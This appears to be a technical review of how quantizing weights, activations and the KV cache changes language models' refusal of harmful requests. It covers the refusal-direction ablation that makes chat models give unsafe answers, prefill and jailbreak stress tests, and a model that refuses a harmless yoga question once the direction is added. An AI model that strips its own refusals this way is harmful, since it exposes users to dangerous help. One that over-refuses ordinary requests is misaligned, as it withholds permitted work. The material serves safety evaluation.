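# Safety effects of activation and KV-cache quantization compared with weight-only quantization

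## Weights, activations, the KV cache and refusal

Quantization stores the numbers in a neural network with fewer bits than the network used in training. Large language models usually start at 16 bits per number, and operators commonly reduce this to 8 or 4, which saves memory and, on suitable hardware, time. Operators can quantize weights, activations and the KV cache. The weights are the model's learned parameters, which stay fixed after training. The activations are the intermediate results the model computes for each input. The KV cache stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the model doesn't have to recompute them for each new token.

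Developers train most chat models to refuse harmful requests. Quantization comes after that training, and engineers have mostly judged it by accuracy on standard tasks and by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text (lower is better). Neither measures whether the model still refuses. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) make this criticism of the whole literature on cache compression in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. There is also reason to worry more about quantizing activations and the cache than about quantizing weights, because activations contain a few very large values, which make rounding coarser for every value that shares a scale with them.

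### One token through one layer

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In LLaMA2-7B, a model from Meta with 32 layers, that vector has 4,096 entries. Each layer adds something to the vector and passes it on, and the running total is the residual stream. Leaving out normalization and word positions, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write a layer as two additions for the token at position i:

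x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

The first addition comes from attention. The layer normalizes the token's vector and multiplies it by three weight matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. It takes the dot product of the query with the key of every token so far, divides by the square root of the vector length d, and applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one. It averages the values using these shares as weights, which gives softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. A fourth matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. The second addition comes from the feed-forward block (the MLP above). In LLaMA2-7B, two matrices, the gate and up projections, expand the vector to 11,008 entries, and a third, the down projection, brings it back to 4,096.

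Those seven matrices are weights, which are the same for every token and every user. Everything else in the passage above is an activation, including the keys and values. Keys and values differ from other activations only in that the model reuses them for later tokens. To produce the next token, each layer compares a new query with all the old keys, so serving software stores the old keys and values instead of recomputing them.

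Weight-only quantization stores the seven matrices in few bits and expands them again before each multiplication, while the activations stay at 16 bits. Weight-activation quantization also rounds the inputs to the multiplications, to gain more speed. Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) point out in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that weight-only quantization helps by moving less data, so its gains level off once arithmetic is the bottleneck; when the weights and activations are both 8-bit integers, the hardware can multiply them directly as integers. KV-cache quantization rounds only the keys and values, after the layer has computed them.

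The usual shorthand gives the bit width of the weights, then that of the activations. W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and W4A4 means 4 bits for both. Some engineers add a third term for the KV cache, as in W4A8KV4.

A rounded weight is wrong by the same amount for every input, so an engineer can measure the error in advance and adjust other weights to compensate. The error in a quantized activation varies with the input, and an error in a token's cached key affects every later attention score computed from that key.

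### The uniform quantizer and its scale

Most of the methods here use a uniform quantizer, which places evenly spaced levels between the smallest and the largest number in a set. In the version that Xu and colleagues use, with b bits:

s = (max − min) / (2^b − 1)

z = round(−min / s)

q = clip(round(x / s + z), 0, 2^b − 1)

x̂ = (q − z) · s

The scale factor s is the distance between neighbouring levels, and the zero point z is the integer that represents the real number zero. The quantizer stores each number x as an integer q, and x̂ is the value the model gets back. A symmetric variant has no zero point and sets the scale factor from the largest absolute value. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2025) writes this scale factor as Δ = max|X| / (2^(b−1) − 1).

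If four activations, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 60, share one scale, their range is 60.3. At 4 bits there are fifteen steps of 4.02 each, the zero point is 0, and all three small numbers become 0. At 8 bits the step is 0.24, so the small numbers stay nonzero but lose precision, with 0.2 becoming 0.24 and 0.4 becoming 0.47. If the three small numbers have their own scale, their range is only 0.7, the 4-bit step falls to 0.047, and none of them is off by more than 0.02. The table adds two floating-point formats, discussed below.

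| Original | 4 bits, shared scale | 8 bits, shared scale | 4 bits, small values apart | FP8 E4M3 | FP8 E5M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.31 | −0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 60 | 60.3 | 60.06 | (own scale) | 60 | 64 |

So four bits are enough for the small values, and the damage comes from larger values quantized in the same set. If rounding errors are spread evenly over one quantization step of size Δ, their variance is Δ²/12, as Czakó and colleagues note. Doubling the largest value in the set doubles Δ, which quadruples the error variance for every other value. Removing one bit has about the same effect.

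A quantizer's granularity is how many numbers share a scale. Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a whole matrix of activations, per-token quantization uses one for each token, and per-channel quantization uses one for each position in the vector. Group quantization lies in between, commonly with one scale for every 64 neighbouring channels, so an outlier can reduce the precision of only the other 63 values in its group. Finer granularity requires extra storage for the scales.

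For ordinary activations, a scale that varies by channel is hard to use. Each entry of the product XW is a sum over channels k of X(i,k)·W(k,j). A scale for token i or output column j is the same for every term, so the hardware can add up integers and multiply by the two scales at the end. Ahmadian and colleagues use this scheme, with one scale per row of activations and one per column of weights. A scale that changes with k would have to be applied to the terms before they are all added, which would interrupt the integer arithmetic. Activations therefore usually get one scale per token, so an oversized channel shares its scale with all the token's other channels.

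The cache allows more freedom in how scales are assigned, as long as the software converts keys back to 16 bits before attention. KIVI, a cache quantizer that Xu and colleagues use in some of their tests, gives the keys a scale per channel and the values a scale per group.

Weights do not change, so their scales can be set once. For activations, the scale can be static or dynamic. A static scale is computed from a calibration set of sample texts and stays fixed in use, while a dynamic scale is computed from the current activations, which takes extra time. A static scale can fail if the calibration texts produce a rare huge activation, which makes the step too wide for the rest, or if a live input produces an activation larger than any in calibration, which the quantizer then clips.

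FP8, or eight-bit floating point, spaces its levels unevenly. Each number has a sign, an exponent that fixes its power of two, and a mantissa that fixes its place between that power and the next. E4M3 has four exponent bits and three mantissa bits, which gives eight levels per doubling and, in the common version, a largest value of 448. E5M2 moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent, which raises the largest value to 57,344 but leaves only four levels per doubling. In the table, FP8 preserves the small numbers next to the 60 without a separate scale for them. But its levels are coarse for large numbers. Near 60, neighbouring E4M3 numbers are 4 apart, compared with 0.24 for the uniform 8-bit quantizer. If a channel's values stay around 60 and the small differences between them matter, it loses more information with FP8 than with 8-bit integers.

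### Outlier channels

The 60 in the example is realistic. Czakó and colleagues ran a 128-token text sample through LLaMA2-7B and recorded the inputs to each kind of matrix. A few channels were large for every token in the inputs to the attention, gate and up projections. In the inputs to the down projections, single tokens had far larger values, above 1,000 in the second and second-to-last layers. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports that the same channels are the outliers whatever the input text, in models from GPT-2 to Llama.

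Czakó and colleagues measured how hard a matrix is to quantize by the spread of its channel magnitudes. By that measure, the weights were generally easier to quantize than the activations, and they showed no sign of substantial outliers. When the group rounded both to 4 bits, a layer's error had a correlation above 0.97 with the spread of its activations, once they excluded four modules with extreme values. The group tested only one model on one short text, and measured layer error but not perplexity or refusal.

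Kaul and colleagues also report results that weaken this contrast. When only the weights of Llama-3.1-8B were quantized, with basic 4-bit rounding, its perplexity rose from 10.2 to about two million. In the models they trained themselves, the largest weights were the ones acting on the outlier channels. Weights therefore have the problem too, and they seem benign in practice partly because the usual quantization methods round them much more carefully than basic rounding does.

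Outlier size varies widely between models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 27 open models and recorded the largest absolute activation in each. It was 132 in one of the Qwen3.5 models and 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it. Within a family, the peak usually grew with the number of parameters, but family mattered far more than size. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, had peaks 14 to 23 times lower than ordinary models of similar size, though this comparison covers only two pairs.

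A small 8-bit test by the same group, with one scale per tensor on eight of the models, shows how the peaks affect quantization noise. The cleanest model kept a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 decibels, or about 800 to 1 in power. Most models with medium or high peaks got 10 to 14 decibels, or between 10 and 25 to 1. Cutting off the top 0.1 per cent of values made the results worse for those models, because the outliers hold most of the signal's power. Two models with low peaks also did poorly, so the maximum value does not fully explain the results.

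Chen and colleagues compared models that were already trained, and they do not claim to have identified a cause. Other groups trained models to test for one, and they all found that outliers depend on the training recipe.

Ahmadian and colleagues trained six-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one training setting at a time and keeping the architecture fixed. They then rounded weights and activations to 8 bits and measured the drop in accuracy on eight tasks. Models trained with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of 0.1 lost 0.09 per cent of their accuracy, compared with 1.36 per cent at a weight decay of 0.001. Gradient clipping made the drop smaller, and dropout made it larger. Models trained in the fp16 number format lost more accuracy than those trained in bf16, which has more exponent bits. With the best settings, a 52-billion-parameter model lost about 0.25 per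 cent.

Kaul and colleagues attribute outliers mainly to the optimizer, which updates the weights during training. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for a bell curve and higher for distributions with heavier tails. Small GPT-2 models had a kurtosis of 140 when trained with Adam, the standard optimizer, and about 3 when trained with plain gradient descent, although they also learned more slowly and ended up worse with plain gradient descent. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, changed both the optimizer and the normalization layers. In a model with 125 million parameters, quantizing weights and activations to 8 bits raised perplexity from 16.00 to 63.4 under the default recipe, but only from 14.71 to 14.87 under theirs.

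If activation rounding is dangerous because of outliers, the danger depends on the model and how it was trained, so a result from one model family may not hold for another.

### Refusal as a direction

A model that has only been pretrained on text will continue a harmful request as readily as any other. Developers then train it to refuse, using examples or human preferences between answers. The two common methods for training on preferences are reinforcement learning from human feedback and direct preference optimization.

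Arditi and colleagues looked for the effect of this training inside the model. They gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at the tokens between the instruction and the model's answer. For each layer and each of these tokens, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones to get a candidate vector. They then chose the candidate that worked best on a separate validation set. They call this vector r the refusal direction, and r̂ is r scaled to unit length.

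They then intervened in two ways. To remove the direction, they subtracted from every activation x its component along r̂:

x′ = x − r̂ r̂ᵀ x

They added the direction, r, to the activations at the layer it came from. They tested both removal and addition in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the direction reduced refusals and led the models to write unsafe answers. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

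The group presents this as an existence proof. Their method for finding the vector relied on several heuristics, and they leave open whether it represents refusal, harm, or something harder to name. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later computed a direction for each of eleven categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, yet steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes two further corrections from 2025. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole cones of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated the direction for recognizing that a request is harmful from the direction for refusing it. Even with these findings, refusal still depends on a small part of a large space, which is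 what matters for quantization.

Rounding adds an error vector e to an activation, and the component of e along the refusal direction is r̂ᵀe. If e points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions, this component is typically only 1/64 of the length of e, because the square root of 4,096 is 64. Modest random noise should therefore have little effect on refusal unless the refusal signal is weak or the request is borderline. Errors from a shared scale are not random in direction, because they can round the same small-valued channels to zero for every token. If refusal depends on those channels, the loss is systematic, but experiments would need to test whether it does.

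### Counting refusals

In these experiments, harmlessness means only how often a model declines harmful requests. Researchers send the model a fixed list of such requests, for example the 520 in AdvBench, and classify the answers.

The oldest way to identify refusals is to search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This takes little compute, but it mislabels answers that apologize and then help, and it can't distinguish useful answers from nonsense. Arditi and colleagues therefore used both a refusal score based on phrases and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to detect harmful content. A model used to classify answers in this way is called a judge model. Some judge models check for harmful content, and others check for refusal.

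Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests whose answers a judge labels harmful. The requests can be made directly, without a jailbreak. Each rate describes one model at one precision, so quantization's effect is the difference between the rates before and after quantization.

Conditional flip rate, which Xu and colleagues use, follows individual requests. It takes the requests that the model refused at 16 bits and reports the share with which the quantized model complies:

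flip rate = (refused at 16 bits and complied with at b bits) / (refused at 16 bits)

The choice of measure affects how large the change appears. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B refused 61.9 per cent of the AdvBench requests, against 63.1 per cent at 16 bits, but the flip rate was 15.2 per cent. The model answered about 50 of the 328 requests it had refused at 16 bits, and refused about 44 that it had previously answered. An operator who relied on the old refusals would call that a loss of safety. But the flip rate counts only changes from refusal to compliance, so any disturbance that reshuffles borderline requests will raise it, even if the model is no more compliant overall. It should be read alongside the refusal rate.

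Judges also make errors. WildGuard, the seven-billion-parameter classifier that Xu and colleagues used, agreed with the final labels of two human annotators on 94 per cent of 200 answers. That is accurate enough to detect a flip rate of 50 per cent, but it is weak support for a measured flip rate of 2 per cent.

Garbled text is harder to classify, because a badly quantized model may stop writing sentences, and then neither "refused" nor "complied" fits. Qwen-2.5-7B with a 4-bit cache is the extreme case. Its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 44,985, which means that it could no longer predict ordinary text. WildGuard still labelled it as complying with 90.3 per cent of the harmful requests that it used to refuse. It also labelled the model as refusing 97.2 per cent of 250 safe XSTest requests, which sound dangerous but are harmless, up from 4.8 per cent. Xu and colleagues interpret such results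 as a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but they could also arise from WildGuard assigning labels to meaningless text.

The human check only partly settles this. Under its rubric, annotators had to label nonsense as a refusal and any answer with usable harmful help as compliance, so a model that produced pure noise would have a flip rate near zero. Qwen's flip rate with human labels was 90.5 per cent, so some of its answers must have been readable. The sample covered four models, each at 16 bits and quantized, which leaves about 25 answers per condition if they were evenly spread.

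Safety measures can disagree when quantization noise reduces a model's output to gibberish. A judge that checks for harmful content will tend to rate the gibberish harmless, so attack success can stay low. A judge that checks for refusals may find none and report a collapse in refusals, even though the model is no help to a user who wants dangerous instructions. The troubling cases are those in which refusals disappear while the text stays fluent, and they can be identified only when perplexity or task accuracy is reported alongside the safety score.

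### The hypothesis

Activations have outlier channels, which weights mostly lack. An outlier stretches the scale it shares with neighbouring values, so at the same number of bits those values lose more precision than weights do. Because refusal depends on a few directions in activation space, quantizing activations or the KV cache should reduce a model's refusals more than quantizing the weights alone.

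The first half of the argument is fairly well supported for models with large outliers and for quantizers with coarse scales. The inference that refusal also suffers is much less certain, because training might place refusal in channels that rounding doesn't damage, or make it strong enough to survive. Rounding the weights can also affect refusal, because every activation is computed from the weights, and an error in them shifts the residual stream for every token.

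The KV cache needs separate treatment because it holds the outputs of the key and value projections, while Czakó and colleagues measured outliers in the inputs. Xu and colleagues describe outlier channels in keys and values too, but these need not match the outliers in the inputs. The cache also allows finer scales than ordinary activations do.

A fair comparison also needs a common measure. Operators usually choose between formats such as W4A16, which has coarser weights, and W8A8, which has coarser activations, rather than between 4-bit weights and 4-bit activations. The memory saved at a given bit width also varies greatly depending on which values are quantized.

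## How much memory each kind of quantization saves

A GPU running a language model stores the weights, the KV cache and the current layer's activations. The weights take up the same amount of memory however many people use the model, while the cache grows by a fixed number of bytes with every token. Quantizing activations saves almost no memory because each layer overwrites the previous layer's activations.

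### Activations outside the cache

The widest activations in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model from Meta, are in the feed-forward block, where each token has two vectors of 14,336 entries. At 16 bits, these vectors take 57 kilobytes per token and can be discarded after the down projection. Reading an 8,192-token prompt in one pass briefly raises the total to 0.47 GB. Rounding with dynamic scales doesn't remove this peak, because the layer computes the activations at 16 bits before rounding them.

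Quantizing both weights and activations to 8 bits (W8A8) takes up as much memory as quantizing only the weights to 8 bits (W8A16). According to the model card for NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B Instruct FP8*, a W8A8 model, reducing the parameters from 16 bits to 8 saves about 50 per cent of memory. The 8-bit activations add speed, since recent NVIDIA GPUs can do twice as many FP8 operations per second as 16-bit ones.

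The fair comparisons are therefore W8A8 with W8A16, and W4A4 with W4A16. If both models in a pair have identical rounded weights, any difference in refusals comes from the activations. The labels don't guarantee identical weights. SmoothQuant, a common method for W8A8, shrinks the large activation channels and enlarges the matching weights to compensate, so its 8-bit weights differ from those of a plain W8A16 model. The label can also omit KV-cache quantization. *FPTQ*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, presents a W4A8 method that also quantizes the KV cache, which saves extra memory and adds a second source of error.

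### Weights and cache in Llama-3.1-8B

Llama-3.1-8B has 8.03 billion parameters. They take 16.1 GB at 16 bits each (1 GB is a billion bytes) and would take 4.0 GB at 4 bits each, a saving of 12.0 GB.

The size of the cache depends on the model's shape. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the 8B model 32 layers, a vector of 4,096 entries and 32 attention heads, which makes 128 entries per head. Groups of four query heads share one key-value head, so there are only 8 of those. AWS gives the formula for the cache in its documentation for serving models on its own chips:

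bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, the KV cache takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token. The first 2 is for the key and the value. *HHR* (2026), a paper on cache retrieval, lists the model's longest context as 131,072 tokens, the same number by coincidence.

| Cached tokens | 16-bit cache | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache | Saved at 4 bits |
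|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.27 GB | 0.13 GB | 0.07 GB | 0.20 GB |
| 8,192 | 1.07 GB | 0.54 GB | 0.27 GB | 0.81 GB |
| 32,768 | 4.29 GB | 2.15 GB | 1.07 GB | 3.22 GB |
| 131,072 | 17.2 GB | 8.59 GB | 4.29 GB | 12.9 GB |

A 4-bit cache saves 98,304 bytes per token. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits saves 12.05 billion bytes, so the cache has to hold about 122,500 tokens to save as much.

The bit width drops out of this calculation as long as it is the same on both sides. Going from 16 bits to b bits removes the fraction 1 − b/16 of the weights and the same fraction of the cache, so the savings are equal when the 16-bit cache is as large as the 16-bit weights:

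N = weight bytes / cache bytes per token = 16.06 billion / 131,072 ≈ 122,500

N is the total number of tokens in all requests the GPU is serving at once. One conversation close to the model's context limit reaches this value of N, and so do 60 conversations of 2,048 tokens each.

The break-even point varies by model. LLaMA2-7B has a separate key-value head for each of its 32 query heads, so its cache takes 524,288 bytes per token and it breaks even at only about 25,700 tokens. Llama 3 70B has nearly nine times the weights of Llama 3 8B but only two and a half times the cache per token, so it breaks even at about 430,000 tokens. Some newer models have sliding-window layers, which cache only the most recent tokens (128 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b), and this raises the break-even point.

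The safety tests use far fewer tokens. Xu and colleagues kept the weights at 16 bits, rounded only the cache, and capped answers at 256 tokens. A one-sentence harmful request and its answer take up perhaps 300 tokens, for which a 4-bit cache on Llama-3.1-8B saves about 30 megabytes. An operator would have to serve about 400 such requests at once to save as much memory as 4-bit weights do. That load is realistic, and the measured flip rates should apply to it because each request has its own cache and rounding errors. The rates apply less well when a single long document accounts for most of the 122,500 tokens, because a harmful request would then come after tens of thousands of rounded keys and values.

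### Scale factors and layers left at 16 bits

Real formats save less than these figures because they store scale factors and leave parts of the model unquantized. *Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death* (Kurtić, Marques and colleagues, 2025) compares formats on the Llama-3.1 family. Its W4A16 models have one scale for every 128 weights. If each scale takes 16 bits, that adds an eighth of a bit per weight, or 0.11 GB for the 8B model. The input embeddings and output head, which convert tokens to vectors and back, also stay at 16 bits. They hold 13 per cent of the 8B model's parameters and take 2.1 GB. The W4A16 model therefore takes about 5.7 GB, a saving of 10.4 GB instead of the 12.0 GB given by the simple calculation. At 8 bits the saving is 7.0 GB, or 43 per cent. NVIDIA's figure of about half is more accurate for the 70B model, where the embeddings and head are only 3 per cent of the total.

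An FP8 cache needs almost no extra memory for scales. vLLM's *Quantized KV Cache*, from the documentation of a widely used open-source serving program, describes using one scale per tensor or one per attention head, so the number of scales doesn't grow with the number of tokens. With finer scales, it does. LMDeploy's *INT4/INT8 KV Cache*, from another serving program's documentation, states that a 4-bit cache fits four times as many blocks, using a scale and a zero point for each head and token. If the scale and zero point take 16 bits each, the factor is closer to 3.8. Storing one of each for every 64 numbers would raise the average from 4 bits per number to 4.5 and lower the factor to 3.6.

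TurboQuant, a low-bit cache format in vLLM, rotates each key to spread its outliers over all the entries, then rounds. According to its code, a 4-bit key of 128 numbers takes 64 bytes plus 2 for its vector length, and a value of the same size takes 64 bytes plus 4 for its scale and zero point. Together they take 134 bytes, compared with 512 at 16 bits. AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* reports the same two totals.

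For ordinary models, vLLM also keeps the first two and last two layers of the cache at 16 bits. Without that, according to a comment in the code, Qwen3-4B dropped about 30 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with the most aggressive settings. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the four 16-bit layers raise the size of the 4-bit cache to 46,400 bytes per token, so it shrinks by a factor of only 2.8. In the 80-layer 70B model, they make up a smaller share of the cache, and the factor is about 3.3.

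With these overheads, a 4-bit cache saves 84,672 bytes per token and 4-bit weights save 10.4 GB, so the two savings are equal at about 122,400 tokens. The corrections to the two savings happen to cancel for this model. If vLLM rounded all 32 layers of the cache, the break-even point would fall to about 107,000 tokens.

### Why operators choose each scheme

Someone running a model on a laptop first needs the weights to fit in memory. An 8 GB graphics card can hold a 5.7 GB model but not a 16 GB one, while the KV cache for a 2,048-token chat takes only 0.27 GB before quantization. Qwen's *llama.cpp* guide explains that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, offers many weight formats for this purpose.

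Smaller weights also make a single conversation faster. To generate one token, the GPU must read essentially all the weights, and it uses each for only one multiplication, so reading them takes most of the time. Kurtić and colleagues timed Llama-3.1-8B on an A6000 GPU with 256-token prompts and 1,024-token answers, one request at a time. An answer took 24.5 seconds at 16 bits, 15.9 seconds with W8A8 and 9.7 seconds with W4A16.

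When many requests run together, the GPU reads each weight once and uses it for the whole batch, so arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, as it already is during prompt processing. W4A16 doesn't speed up the arithmetic. On the same GPU under heavy load, W8A8 served on average 1.38 times as many requests per second as the 16-bit model, while W4A16 served only 1.08 times as many. On the 405-billion-parameter model with H100 GPUs, however, the two formats performed about the same. An operator who picks W8A8 over W4A16 is usually accepting higher memory use in exchange for higher throughput.

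In principle, W4A4 combines the smallest weights with the fastest arithmetic. But Kurtić and colleagues found in 2025 that W4A4 methods still lost accuracy and lacked robust support in fast serving software.

Long contexts are the main reason to quantize the cache, which fills memory and has to be read again for every new token. In *The State of FP8 KV-Cache and Attention Quantization in vLLM*, Kübler, Kurtić and colleagues measured how the time per token grows with context length for Llama-3.1-8B on one H100. It was 6.44 milliseconds plus 4.37 milliseconds for every 100,000 tokens of context with a 16-bit cache, and 6.58 plus 2.37 with an FP8 cache. FP8 is therefore faster beyond about 7,000 tokens, and they suggest staying at 16 bits below that length. This threshold is for speed and is separate from the 122,500 tokens at which the memory savings are equal.

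They also tested the model under load, with eight simultaneous requests, each with about 20,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens. Near the end of their answers, these requests together hold about 176,000 tokens in the cache, which takes up 23 GB at 16 bits, more than the weights. Switching to FP8 raised output per second by 14.9 per cent, partly because this configuration also rounds the queries to FP8 and computes attention at 8 bits. Rounding the queries saves no memory, so a safety test of this configuration measures the effects of 8-bit attention as well as those of a smaller cache.

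In *A First Comprehensive Study of TurboQuant*, Kurtić, Goin and Marques found that a 4-bit TurboQuant cache held up to 3.4 times as many tokens as a 16-bit cache, while an FP8 cache held twice as many. But the software has to expand the 4-bit cache to 16 bits before attention, which cut throughput on Llama-3.3-70B to 75 per cent of the 16-bit figure. They recommend FP8 as the default, 4 bits where memory is the main constraint, and 16 bits where memory is plentiful.

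AMD describes a workload that needs a 4-bit cache, with 32 clients that each have a 32,000-token history. Even an FP8 cache filled the GPU's memory, so the GPU spent most of its time recomputing discarded histories, and the median wait for the first token was 13.9 seconds. With a 4-bit cache, all the histories fit and the median wait fell to 0.89 seconds. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same workload would need about 134 GB of cache at 16 bits, more than eight times the size of the model's weights.

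Operators can also quantize both the weights and the cache. At its full context of 131,072 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B needs 33.2 GB at 16 bits, and 14.3 GB with W4A16 weights and an FP8 cache. Either change alone could fit the model on a 24 GB card if it were aggressive enough. Using only 4-bit weights reduces the total to 22.9 GB, which fits, but using only an FP8 cache reduces it to 24.7 GB, which is slightly too much.

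### Comparisons matched on memory

The table applies these figures to the kinds of comparison that safety experiments allow. All amounts are for Llama-3.1-8B and include scale factors and the parts left at 16 bits.

An unmatched comparison can still be informative in one direction. If a W8A8 model loses more refusals than a W4A16 model despite having more precise weights and saving less memory, that is good evidence that quantizing the activations caused the extra loss. If the W4A16 model loses more, its less precise weights may be the whole explanation, and 8-bit activations could still cause some damage.

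| Comparison | Memory saved | Matched? |
|---|---|---|
| W8A8 and W8A16 | 7.0 GB each | Yes |
| W4A4 or W4A8, and W4A16 | 10.4 GB each | Yes, if the cache is at 16 bits in both |
| W8A8 and W4A16 | 7.0 GB and 10.4 GB | No |
| Rounded activations with 16-bit weights, and W4A16 | Almost none and 10.4 GB | No |
| FP8 cache and 8-bit weights | 65,536 bytes per token and 7.0 GB | At about 106,500 cached tokens |
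| FP8 cache and W4A16 | 65,536 bytes per token and 10.4 GB | At about 158,000 cached tokens |
| 4-bit cache and W4A16 | 84,672 bytes per token and 10.4 GB | At about 122,400 cached tokens |
| FP8 cache and a 16-bit cache with half its entries deleted | Half the cache each | Yes, at any length |

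## What quantizing the weights alone does to refusal

Weight-only quantization provides the baseline for judging how activation or cache quantization affects refusal. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), an early study by Hong and colleagues (2024) found that moderate 4-bit quantization can in some cases preserve or even improve a model's trustworthiness. Later studies disagree about how much refusal changes and in which direction.

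### Fixed errors and input-dependent errors

If W is a weight matrix and Ŵ is the matrix the model gets back after rounding, the rounding error is E = Ŵ − W. For an input vector x, the layer computes

Ŵx = Wx + Ex

If the layer instead rounds the input and keeps the original weights, the input becomes x + e(x), and the result is

W(x + e(x)) = Wx + We(x)

E stays fixed and reaches the activations only through the product Ex, while e(x) changes from token to token.

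An outlier in x multiplies only one column of the weight error E, but it increases the activation error e(x) in every entry that shares its quantization scale.

Rounding the weights introduces a fixed error. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) explain that GPTQ, a common 4-bit method, compensates by choosing rounded weights Ŵ that minimize ‖ŴX − WX‖², where W is the original weights and X holds inputs from sample texts. AWQ, another common method, rescales the weights before rounding them, also to keep the layer's output close to the original. Because the error is fixed, researchers can store, shuffle, reverse or double it in experiments.

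### Two models that moved in opposite directions

Kaya (2026) asks in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* whether a 4-bit model refuses differently because of its particular rounding error, or whether any error of that size would have the same effect.

Kaya tested the small chat models Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit format rounds each weight to the nearest level and uses one scale for every 64 weights, which comes to 4.5 bits per weight. One main test was a prefill test on 562 harmful requests, which measures how easily the models stop refusing. The other used 400 held-out prompts from WildJailbreak, a public set of jailbreak prompts. The models always chose the most likely next token, and a judge model labelled the replies. Kaya fixed the main tests before collecting their data, but recorded the plan in a private repository.

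The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of prompts the model complied with when Kaya replaced the 16-bit weights with 4-bit ones. A positive number means more compliance. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals from resampling the prompts, except for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B in the prefill test, where the intervals are 90 per cent. The first column uses the same 562 requests without prefill.

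| Model | Direct requests | Prefill test | Jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +2.7 [+1.2, +4.3] | +6.2 [+2.8, +9.8] | −2.3 [−6.5, +2.0] |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −2.0 [−3.6, −0.5] | 0.0 [−3.0, +3.0] | −10.3 [−14.0, −6.2] |
| Qwen3-4B | +0.2 [0.0, +0.5] | −1.6 [−3.6, +0.4] | +3.8 [+0.2, +7.5] |

After correction for multiple tests, three of these shifts remain significant: both increases in Qwen2.5-3B and the jailbreak result for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama became less compliant but no better at recognizing harm, since it also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent at 16 bits).

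The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of prefill replies by hand, and the increase under those labels was 19.4 points, with an interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The judge had missed many replies that began to comply and then hit the 128-token limit. The direction of the shift is the same under the judge's labels and the hand labels.

With 8-bit weights, the three models' compliance in the prefill test changed by +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, and all the intervals include zero. The flip rate, which is the share of prompts on which the judge's label changed, was 9.6, 10.1 and 3.0 per cent, but nearly as many replies changed in one direction as in the other.

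### Random errors of the same size

To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya built models whose weights differed from the original by the same amount as in the 4-bit model. The study did this for the two clearest cases, Qwen2.5-3B in the prefill test and Llama-3.2-3B in the jailbreak test. For each weight matrix, Kaya computed E and then made these variants:

- The mirror, W − E, reverses the sign of every error.
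- Three permuted models shuffle the errors within each group of 64 weights, so each group keeps the same set of error values in a different order.
- Three Gaussian models replace E with random noise, scaled so that each row has the same length as the corresponding row of E.
- Two scaled models add half of E and twice E.

All of these ran with ordinary 16-bit weights. As a check, Kaya also built W + E, which should behave like the 4-bit model. It raised compliance by 4.8 points in Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 10.7 points in Llama-3.2-3B, close to the real 4-bit results.

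| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, prefill test | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 [+2.8, +9.8] | −10.3 [−14.0, −6.2] |
| Mean of six random errors | +0.4 [−2.1, +2.8] | −1.1 [−4.0, +1.8] |
| Real minus random | +5.8 [+3.0, +8.7] | −9.1 [−12.3, −5.9] |
| Mirror | −3.0 [−6.0, 0.0] | +3.7 [−0.2, +7.8] |
| Half the real error | +2.7 [−0.5, +5.9] | −5.8 [−9.2, −2.2] |
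| Twice the real error | +10.7 [+6.4, +14.9] | −17.8 [−22.5, −12.8] |

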